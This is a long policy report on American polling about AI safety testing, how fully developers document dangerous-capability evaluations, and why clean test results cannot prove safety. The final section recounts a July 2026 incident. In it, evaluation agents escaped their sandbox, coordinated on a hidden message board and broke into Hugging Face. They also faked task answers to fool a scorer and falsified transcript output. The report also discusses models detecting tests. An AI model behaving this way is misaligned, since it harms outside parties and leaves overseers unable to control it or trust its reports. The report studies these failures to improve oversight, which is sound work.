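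Other pollsters asked about checks before release. In its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), the Bullfinch Group asked whether AI companies should be "required to prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public". For the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers at the University of Maryland had people read arguments on both sides before they answered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) report polling from June 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports polling from late September, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

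| Poll | Sample and dates | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation | 1,202 adults, July 30–August 7, 2025 | AI that makes important decisions about people must pass a test before general use | 79% | 20% |
| Bullfinch Group | 2,000 adults, September 6–11, 2025 | Companies must prove systems safe before public release | 76% | 12% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 10–11, 2026 | Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
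| Verasight | 1,690 adults, June 18–19, 2026 | Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% | 11% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 adults, September 24–27, 2026 | Companies must meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% | 9% |

Much of the gap between 71 and 89 percent comes from people without an opinion. About 16 percent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents took no side, whereas Verasight's two figures add up to 100 percent. Among people who took a side, support ranges from about 80 to 91 percent across the five polls.

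Demand Progress, which published the Bullfinch poll, and the AI Policy Institute are advocacy groups with a stake in the result. The institute and the Maryland researchers used opt-in panels, whose members volunteer for surveys and may differ from other people in ways that weighting can't correct. But Quinnipiac, a university pollster, found even higher support, so the sponsors' influence probably doesn't explain the majority.

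### How much the wording matters

Quinnipiac presented slower development as a drawback in its question, but many Americans would not see it as one because they already think AI is developing too fast. In a poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64 percent held that view and only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

In the Quinnipiac poll, 69 percent of respondents said it was important to stay ahead of China in AI, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). But in April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between keeping that lead and having stricter rules. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might fall behind, according to Swartz (2026) in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind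 China)*. More Republicans favoured the rules than opposed them, though by a smaller margin than other voters.

Mentioning China seems to reduce support for regulation somewhat. In a 2024 survey by America's New Majority Project, a plurality thought that Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to Americans' safety than rapid development in the United States, but only a minority wanted rapid development.

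The Maryland researchers came closest to showing people a full list of the drawbacks of mandatory testing. Their respondents read five arguments for it and five against, and each of the ten convinced a majority. For example, 60 percent were convinced by the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation and forfeit many of AI's benefits, and 69 percent by the argument that officials could build their own political bias into the tests. Yet 79 percent favoured the proposal at the end.

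This is the best evidence that support for testing holds up against counterarguments. It also shows how readily people agree with a reasonable-sounding statement, which probably inflates the results of shorter polls. The proposal covered programs that make decisions about things like loans, hiring and medical coverage, and the test would look for bias, weak security and regulatory violations. A person could want this without having a view on whether Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, should be tested on virology.

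The AI Policy Institute varied the wording of questions about federal oversight within a single survey, and support ranged from 59 percent for national-security testing of the most capable models to 78 percent for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. When the institute asked people simply to agree or disagree that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", 86 percent agreed. Few people would object to an off switch in principle, so that result is weak evidence of what they would accept in a law.

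Wording matters most when people are asked about stopping AI altogether. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two-thirds of adults supported pausing its development immediately until developers had proved it safe. A year later, Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, and only 30 percent chose to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while another 47 percent preferred to slow down.

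The AI Policy Institute's results help explain the difference. Voters chose a temporary ban on more powerful systems over no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but preferred mandatory standards to the same ban by 66 to 21. Many people who support a pause in a yes-or-no poll would probably settle for strict testing if the pollster offered it.

### Who should do the testing?

In a 2025 Gallup survey that allowed more than one answer, 72 percent of people wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48 percent wanted the government to, and 37 percent wanted each company to test its own. A question about "testing" that doesn't specify the tester therefore wouldn't measure these large differences.

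Distrust of the companies is probably part of the reason. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But in a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, 54 percent still gave the technology industry a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, slightly more than the 51 percent who gave it to the federal government (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). A voter could, without contradiction, expect Heron's developer to make the model safe and want someone else to check.

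Verasight asked people whom they trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, the US government or the model's developer, Anthropic. Fifty-six percent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30 percent chose the government and 14 percent chose Anthropic. A legislator could fairly cite these polls as support for independent evaluation, but not for any particular evaluator, test or pass mark.

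People approve of both voluntary and mandatory review when pollsters ask about them separately. In an Institute for Family Studies poll cited in *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* (Urwin, 2026), more than 80 percent of Americans supported President Trump's plan to test models before release. That plan became the voluntary order of June 2026. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose, they preferred mandatory review to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent, though only half of voters under 35 preferred it.

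### Has opinion changed?

Americans are more worried about AI than they were in early 2025. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) included the same questions in April 2025 and March 2026. The share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent, and the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate it rose from 69 to 74 percent. The share expecting more harm than good was 53 percent in September, so the Hugging Face attack doesn't seem to have increased it.

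A longer series makes the change look less like a steady trend. Since 2023, Gallup and Bentley University have asked about AI's overall effect, with "equal amounts of harm and good" as one possible answer. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40 percent said "more harm" in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. The 2026 share is almost the same as in 2023, so a sharp turn against AI appears only when 2026 is compared with 2025 alone.

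Support for strict AI rules has been steadier than worry about AI. Change Research found majorities for stricter rules in both March 2025 and April 2026, though it described the downside of such rules differently each time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026) covers two surveys with mostly the same respondents. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65 percent in February and March 2026 and 68 percent in June and July, which was not a statistically significant change. Opposition to new data centers nearby rose much more over the same months, from 49 to 61 percent.

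Most Americans already wanted strict rules in the spring of 2025, several months before California enacted SB 53, so a sudden public demand for safety evidence does not explain the new laws.

### Why worried people keep using AI

More than a billion people worldwide use AI. In the Annenberg survey of June and July 2026, 79 percent of US adults said they had used it in the past month. Use has grown along with worry. The share of Quinnipiac respondents who said they had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 percent in April 2025 to 51 percent in March 2026.

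A sceptic could argue that people don't mean what they tell pollsters, because if they really thought AI was dangerous, they would avoid it or at least choose the developer with the best safety record. The objection has some force, since answering a survey commits people to nothing and switching chatbots is easy.

One person giving up AI would do almost nothing to reduce the largest risks. If a nurse who worried about engineered viruses stopped using Heron, she would lose its help with her paperwork, and a stranger could still ask it about viruses. A law requiring tests would apply to every user, so she can reasonably support the law and keep using the model. Annenberg's figures fit this explanation. Among people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 63 percent said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 71 percent of people who hadn't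 used it at all.

### The coalition letter to the Senate

On September 16, 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. The letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, asks for three things in any federal law on AI:

- mandatory safety standards for advanced AI, which the government would set and enforce;
- mandatory, independent evaluation of advanced models and of how companies develop them, including before companies use the models internally;
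- a national minimum that leaves states free to add stricter rules.

In polls, majorities support measures much like the first two requests. On the third, the AI Policy Institute found little support for overriding the states. Only 16 percent of voters wanted to forbid state AI laws altogether, while 50 percent would allow them until a federal law exists and 20 percent would allow them permanently.

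The signatories rely mainly on that summer's incidents of AI agents escaping human oversight and on whistleblowers' accounts. They mention "rising public concern" only briefly and cite no polls. The coalition is still one way public opinion reaches Congress. It includes the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, and Public Citizen, a consumer organisation usually associated with the left, so senators of either party could find a group they knew among the signatories. Some signatories had also commissioned or published polls, such as the Future of Life Institute's survey about a pause.

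Thirteen days later, Trump announced an agreement with AI company leaders after a White House lunch. According to Claims Journal, the companies promised third-party safety assessments and stronger internal controls, in place of new federal rules. The coalition got part of what it wanted on independent evaluation, but no legal requirement.

### What the midterm elections showed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, after candidates from both parties campaigned against aspects of AI. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale describes AI as a newly prominent issue and expects it to top the new Congress's agenda. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

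Polling before the election fits Transformer's reading better. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither. An issue on which the parties are almost level is unlikely to explain a large victory for one of them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, which is some evidence against Transformer's reading, though people who already dislike a president tend to disapprove of his handling of most things.

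Broad agreement may have made safety testing less useful as a campaign issue. In nearly all the competitive states and districts surveyed for Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026), two-thirds of both Democrats and Republicans supported government tests for AI that makes critical decisions. A candidate can't gain much by supporting something the opponent's voters also want, unless the opponent publicly opposes it.

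Money and organisation may have mattered more. Transformer found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups favouring safety rules did well, which could make members of Congress less afraid to vote for regulation. It now considers strong AI legislation much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it.

That legislation might not require safety evidence from frontier developers. According to WilmerHale, candidates talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Congress could respond to all three without requiring anyone to test a model like Heron before release.

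## How much can outsiders learn from published evaluation reports?

Outsiders can usually find out which tests a leading AI developer ran on a new model and what the model scored, though some developers publish almost nothing. Outsiders often can't tell whether the tests were any good, because the developer leaves out basic details, such as how hard the testers tried or how well experts did on the same questions.

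### What a reader needs to know about a test

Suppose the system card for Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, contains this entry:

> Heron answered 60 percent of questions correctly on a virology benchmark, compared with 48 percent for our previous model. We consider its biological risk low.

A reader can't tell from this whether 60 percent is alarming or reassuring. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 normally apply to one test. Each has a minimum version worth half a point and a fuller version worth a whole point. An entry written to meet the criteria might look like this:

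> This test measures whether Heron can solve laboratory problems that would otherwise stop a novice from growing a known virus. It covers written advice, not manual skill. We used all 200 multiple-choice questions. In a typical question, the model must pick the faulty step that contaminated a cell culture from a list of five. Three outside virologists wrote the answer key and two others checked it. The version on sale scored 60 percent but refused 30 questions. A version without safeguards, which could search the web and reason in steps, averaged 72 percent over ten runs (95 percent confidence interval: 66 to 78). Twelve virologists with doctorates averaged 45 percent (39 to 51). We recruited them through a professional society, paid them by the hour, and gave them eight hours and web access. Before the test, we told a government institute that a score below 40 percent would be strong evidence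 that Heron lacked this ability. Heron scored far higher, so we assume it can give novices expert advice, and we have added filters. We judge the remaining risk with these filters to be low. We would have released Heron without them if it had scored below 40 percent on this test and our two other virology tests. We expect users to get slightly better results within six months, and our next model may reach our higher threshold. The safety team had nine days to study the results. One of its six members wanted outsiders to attack the filters for longer, but the chief executive heard the objection and went ahead.

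The original figure of 60 percent was accurate, but the repaired entry gives a very different impression. It shows that Heron does better than the specialists and that its original score was low partly because it refused 15 percent of the questions.

The new entry begins with a novice and a known virus because STREAM's criteria on threat relevance require the developer to identify who might misuse the model and how, and to explain why the test bears on that danger. The name "virology benchmark" alone could refer to questions about vaccines. The developer also has to state which scores, if any, would show that the model has or lacks the ability. A sample question lets readers judge the difficulty, and the developer can redact sensitive parts.

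The criteria on test construction and grading matter most when answers are open-ended. If Heron had to write laboratory plans, a person or a model would have to mark them. Under STREAM, a report should include human markers' qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed. For an automatic marker, it should include the model used, its instructions, and whether anyone compared its marks with an expert's. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that some models give higher marks to answers from their own model family, so the choice of marker could raise or lower Heron's score.

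The criteria on elicitation cover the version tested, the safeguards that were on, and the effort made to get the model's best performance. Under model performance, STREAM asks for typical and often maximum scores, because a single dangerous answer could cause harm. It also asks for a measure of uncertainty and for results under other conditions. Heron's developer had apparently run the test both with and without safeguards, but the first entry gave only the lower score.

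A human baseline needs as much care as the model's test. If the virologists had been tired, rushed or badly paid, their average would have been too low and Heron would have looked more dangerous than it is. A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison.

The last group of criteria concerns interpretation and is probably the most uncomfortable for a company. It covers what evidence would have changed the conclusion, whether the company had committed to that interpretation beforehand, how long staff had to consider the results, and whether anyone disagreed. If a company decides what counts as a worrying score only after seeing the results, it can always set the threshold so that its own score is acceptable.

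STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a poor test can earn full marks, and full marks would not prove that Heron is safe. Developers can keep hazardous details private if they show them to an independent body that confirms in the report that it has seen them. All other details must appear in the report, even if they are already in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

McCaslin and colleagues say a report must fully satisfy every applicable criterion to be sufficient for independent scrutiny. This seems too strict, because a reader checking Heron's score needs to know which version was tested but doesn't need a forecast of how the next model will do.

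### What three leading companies reported in 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped to write the standard. They chose these reports, all from spring 2025, because they were among the most detailed then available. For most tests, two of the researchers graded each entry separately and the whole group settled disagreements. They then gave the companies a chance to object.

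The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. The Opus 4 report's best result on any test was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19. A report that combined the best practice from all three would have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, including 8 in full. None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the company would have reached a different conclusion.

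Some of the omissions could mislead a careful reader. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one right answer, and both scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent. Readers of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. However, OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the report came out.

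Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and roughly level on the rest. On one test the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison favors Gemini. Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge but showed none of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the test required Opus 4 to recall facts or to plan an attack.

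Many of these gaps would be easy to fix. A developer could copy the number of questions and the expert scores from the benchmark's original paper. Full details of elicitation are harder to publish, since they might help attackers or competitors.

These results are now dated, and three reports from one season don't represent the whole industry. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. Some 2026 system cards include the kind of detail needed to meet STREAM's criteria, such as the expert average in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 and the rule for scoring refusals in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. But these are individual entries, and a fair comparison with 2025 would require grading the whole documents.

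### Who ran the test?

STREAM calls for relatively little information about the people who carry out an evaluation. Suppose Heron's developer picked and paid an outside firm, gave it nine days with the public version, and edited its findings before publication. The repaired entry could leave all of this out and still do well under STREAM.

The audit card, which Staufer and colleagues proposed in April 2025, is meant to disclose the evaluators' expertise and background, how they were selected and paid, what access, time and computing power they had, and who reviewed their work. It should also state what would make the results obsolete, such as substantial further training. The card can be a section of a system card.

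Staufer and colleagues compared 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 with this template. They marked each report on nine topics, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. As with STREAM, the marks were for disclosure, so a report that admitted nobody had reviewed its methods, and justified this, could get full marks for review.

| Topic | Average score out of 2 |
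|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity, including selection and payment | 0.15 |
| All nine topics | 0.86 |

Outside evaluators were no more open about integrity than developers. The survey's seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes all scored zero on it. Only three of the 20 reports gave any information about integrity, mostly about people hired for human baselines rather than the evaluators themselves. An outside name makes a report more persuasive, but readers had no way to judge how much weight to give that name.

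The completeness of reports also varied within companies. The average scores of four Google documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so even a company that could write a fairly complete report didn't always do so.

### Can readers compare one score with another?

A buyer choosing between Heron and a rival needs to know whether both developers ran the same test in the same way. Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards, an online tool from June 2026, to help with this. It gathers published results from leaderboards, companies and researchers, and links each score to an identified model and a specific part of a benchmark. In one of their examples, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH refers to accuracy on the advanced questions in a related test, MATH-500.

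When two results for the same model and measure differ by more than 5 percent, the tool flags the difference and lists any settings that changed, but the settings are often unreported. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the maximum length of an answer or the "temperature", which controls how random the model's answers are. For tests of AI agents, the plan and limits of the evaluation were missing every time.

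In 180 cases, both a developer and an independent party had reported on the same model and benchmark. The developers supplied none of the basic evaluation settings, while the independent parties supplied 16.6 percent of them.

Only 1.8 percent of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party, and 7.2 percent of those showed a difference above the threshold. But in a narrower set of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 showed a difference above the threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, which the threshold does not account for. Still, a regulator who has only one developer's score should be wary of treating a lead of a few points as real.

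Unreported runs are much harder to detect. If Heron's developer ran the benchmark five times and published only the best result, the entry could look complete. The usual remedy in other sciences is preregistration, where researchers record their plan before they start so that others can notice a missing result. Evaluation Cards have a field for a link to such a plan, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

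### Late and missing reports

None of these standards helps when a company publishes no report. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model publicly. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August. Reed and colleagues also found that some companies had no report on their flagship model, or had written too little about chemical and biological tests for their reports to be compared with STREAM.

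If a report comes out even three weeks after a model's release, outsiders can't object to a weak test before the release. For an open-weight model, a late report may be useless, because the developer can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

SB 53 has since made some of these delays riskier, because California can now fine a large developer that releases a new frontier model without a transparency report. But a short summary of the risk assessment may be enough to comply.

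Thin reporting was still common in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found "little to no substance to assess" in the risk assessments of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. Some of the four may have published model cards, but a reader would have learned very little about dangerous capabilities from anything they published.

### Company grades in 2026

The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by June 3, 2026. The evidence comes mainly from public documents, plus a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.

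| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

(The index's text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, which fits its score better.)

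The risk assessment grade is the most relevant here because it covers dangerous-capability tests, elicitation and outside review. The reviewers credited the top three companies with documented methods, including tests on model versions that don't refuse requests. But they found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the index examined. Such a trial compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Anthropic had described one in its 2025 report on Claude 4, so at least one company knew how to run them.

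The reviewers also found almost no fully independent checking of the companies' own evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, saying that the testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. This disclosure made OpenAI easier to criticise than companies that disclosed nothing on the subject.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that public evidence makes it hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that doesn't describe its practices. An F for Mistral is therefore good evidence that outsiders can't verify its safety work, but weaker evidence that it does none.

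### How far do the criteria decide the result?

A company can do well in one index and badly in another. The *AI Transparency Atlas* scores xAI at about 80 percent, which puts it in a leading group with Microsoft and Anthropic, while the *AI Safety Index* gives xAI an F overall.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used an automated system to score documentation for 50 models. The system searches the web for material on each topic in a fixed list, and three language models label what it finds as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, by majority vote. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3. Safety evaluations make up 25 percent of the total score, and critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks make up 20 percent. A description of the model's architecture counts for 4 percent, the same as all risk mitigations combined.

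The Atlas therefore measures whether a company has written about a topic. xAI could earn points for a detailed page on cyber risk even if the test it described was weak. The *AI Safety Index* asks experts how good the work is, and one expert found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, including no data on whether its models could automate AI research. The two assessments of xAI were about half a year apart, so part of the difference between them could reflect a real change at the company.

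The *AI Safety Index* gives an overall grade that covers military work, protection for whistleblowers and lawsuits over suicides, as well as evaluations. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A campaigning institute can reasonably care about that endorsement, but a hospital that wants to know whether Heron's biology tests are well documented should ignore it. The index also lets each expert decide how much weight to give the indicators within an area.

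According to Mamirov and colleagues, the May 2024 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index relied on information that developers supplied directly. This can reveal facts that can't be found through a web search, but a company that cooperates may look more open than its public documents are.

Scores for safety frameworks measure what companies promise, whereas evaluation reports contain results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion from its competitors would have scored 51 percent.

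Those numbers are low partly because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed risk for decades. But impossible standards don't explain the gap between 18 and 51 percent, because each of the commitments involved had already been made by at least one company. Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap in governance, which includes audits and deciding who has the final say. They also criticised phrases such as "may consider", which make it hard to tell whether a company has broken a commitment.

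Heron's developer could score well on this scale by writing a precise framework before testing anything, and could score badly despite excellent tests if that framework was vague. The range of 8 to 34 percent therefore doesn't measure how well companies test their models.

For most purposes, the results on individual criteria are more useful than the totals. A regulator can act on the finding that no report gave a full account of elicitation, but would find it much harder to know what to do about an overall grade of C+.

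### Are longer reports better?

Readers need more detail to check a test, so the repaired entry on Heron is about ten times as long as the original. A developer with a dozen tests would need several more pages, although STREAM lets it describe shared methods once.

Length is a poor guide to quality. The o3 report met more than half of the applicable criteria for one biology test but little more than a third for another. Extra pages can also make a report harder to use. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and found recurring complaints about technical jargon, inconsistent formats and details scattered across several sources.

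Policymakers are among the readers who most need a plain answer, but they may have little time to look for one. Some of the ten experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers read evaluation reports only at a high level and that evaluators use them more. An official with an hour for Heron's system card will probably read the conclusions and trust them.

One solution is to give different readers different views of the same evidence. Evaluation Cards have a research mode with the full settings and a summary mode. If a setting is missing, the summary includes a plain warning that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model. This is better than publishing only a summary, because a sceptical reader can still check the details.

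Dhar and colleagues propose a much shorter format, the EvalCard, which is a separate project despite its similar name. It is a set of tables listing the languages, abilities and safety features that evaluators have tested. The card they filled in for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, has eleven rows of results for knowledge, mathematics, coding and other abilities, but its section for safety evaluations is blank. A reader could easily miss such a gap in a long technical report.

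## Can test results show that a model is safe?

Test results alone can't show that a model is safe, though they can show that it is dangerous or that a particular failure is rare under the test conditions. Attackers try things that testers didn't, companies change their products after testing, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### What a clean result proves

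Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, sends it 300 dangerous requests and Heron refuses them all. Heron might never fail, or it might fail occasionally and the testers were lucky. If it fails with probability p on each request, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is called a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, and for 300 trials it is about 1 percent.

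A failure rate of 1 percent would mean 10,000 failures in a million similar requests. Heron's real rate may be far lower, but this test can't show that. To lower the upper bound to one failure in a million, the developer would need about 3 million trials without a failure. Whether 1 percent is good enough depends on the harm, because 10,000 rude answers would be a nuisance, but a single complete recipe for a virus could be a catastrophe.

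Even the 1 percent figure relies on generous assumptions, including that the graders recognise every failure and that the trials are independent. If the 300 requests are really 30 questions reworded ten times each, they may provide little more evidence than 30 trials, which puts the bound at nearly 10 percent.

Above all, the trials have to resemble real use. A random sample of ordinary requests can show a lot about how a model behaves with ordinary users, but an attacker doesn't choose requests at random. If one attempt in 10,000 gets past Heron's filters, someone who uses a program to make 10,000 varied attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. That person can then reuse and share whatever worked, so the failure rate that matters may be close to 100 percent.

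Developers mostly test their models against attacks they have already seen. In its 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI measured resistance to "known jailbreaks" drawn from human testers and an academic benchmark. A good result is useful because many attackers will copy old tricks, but the 3/n rule gives no bound for attacks invented after the test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, or isolated computing environment, that the company had tested and validated. They got out by combining previously unknown software flaws, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They then broke into Hugging Face, and California is now suing over the attack.

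OpenAI was running a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym on several models, mainly an internal research model that it did not plan to release. It had reduced the safeguards to find out what the models could do. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some may have no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to work separately.

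METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's cooperation but without payment. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and July 13, 700 of whom joined the attack. Others stayed out, and some wrote in their reasoning that the hacking was unethical. Running only one or a few agents would therefore have been a poor way to find out how this model behaves.

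Within four hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any ExploitGym task without solving it. They spent the following days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, because they had read that the scorer would check how they had found each answer. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

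The scores alone would have misled readers. They included credit for tasks on which the agents had only cheated, and they did not show the much more alarming skills the agents had used to break into a real company. The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. Agents had deliberately falsified output in more than 7 percent of those the investigators examined, although Greenblatt says these trials were easy to notice and the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

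The incident also shows that testing can itself be dangerous. The most informative tests often run without safeguards, which may also make them the riskiest. Here, part of the risk fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in it.

OpenAI could have run this evaluation more safely. It already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI found afterwards that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. One internal team had also noticed warning signs in late May, when it saw an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access. The staff who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 didn't understand the significance of this, and the evaluations resumed.

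Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible only after an internal alert on July 19.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

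### Weak elicitation

A model can do badly on a test because the testers gave it too little time, computing power or help. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack had unusually large reasoning budgets. One of them concluded that its task had no legitimate solution and passed its work to another agent, which had the same task and a larger budget. The second agent then organised much of the research into cheating. OpenAI thinks the agents achieved far more by pooling their work than any one of them might have achieved alone. A test of single agents on small budgets could easily have missed all this.

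New techniques can make a test result out of date even if the model's weights never change. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. Testers usually have days or weeks to find the best technique, while users can keep looking for as long as the model is available.

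The developer could make a low score more convincing by reporting Heron's results at several budgets. If the score stops rising well before the largest budget, more effort of the same kind probably wouldn't raise it further. If it is still rising at the largest budget, the testers haven't found Heron's limit.

### Differences between the tested model and the product

After the attack, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model tries to compromise computer infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. This is good for ChatGPT's users, but a result from one setup may be very weak evidence of how the model behaves in the other.

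Suppose the model Heron misbehaves once in 1,000 trials in the developer's public app, and once in 10 without the app's safeguards. A 300-trial test of the app would find no misbehavior about three times in four. But the developer's own engineers might be using a version much closer to the one without safeguards.

Testing only the bare model, by contrast, can make a well-protected product look less safe than it is. A developer that uses Heron both with and without safeguards needs test results for both.

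### Tests that models have outgrown

Before the July incident, OpenAI's models had between them produced correct answers to 700 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. If many of the remaining 198 are impossible, a model that was much better at hacking would score only slightly higher. Mythos 5.1 already outscores experts on one virology test, and a higher score would provide little evidence about whether it could guide a novice through the practical work.

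Safeguard tests can also stop measuring improvement once models get perfect scores. The system card for o3 and o4-mini includes perfect scores for avoiding unsafe answers to requests for self-harm instructions, so the same test can't show whether a later model is any better.

Testers can write harder questions, but a very hard test gives a model more reason to look for a way around it, particularly if the model has no acceptable way to give up. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the ExploitGym tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from the 198 that its models had never solved. OpenAI is expanding its use of training graders that reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

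### Evaluation awareness

Some models can tell when they are in a test, and Bengio and colleagues say this has become more common. This is a problem for the clean-test arithmetic, which assumes that Heron behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If it doesn't, a larger test will measure Heron's behavior in tests more precisely but won't show how it behaves in real use.

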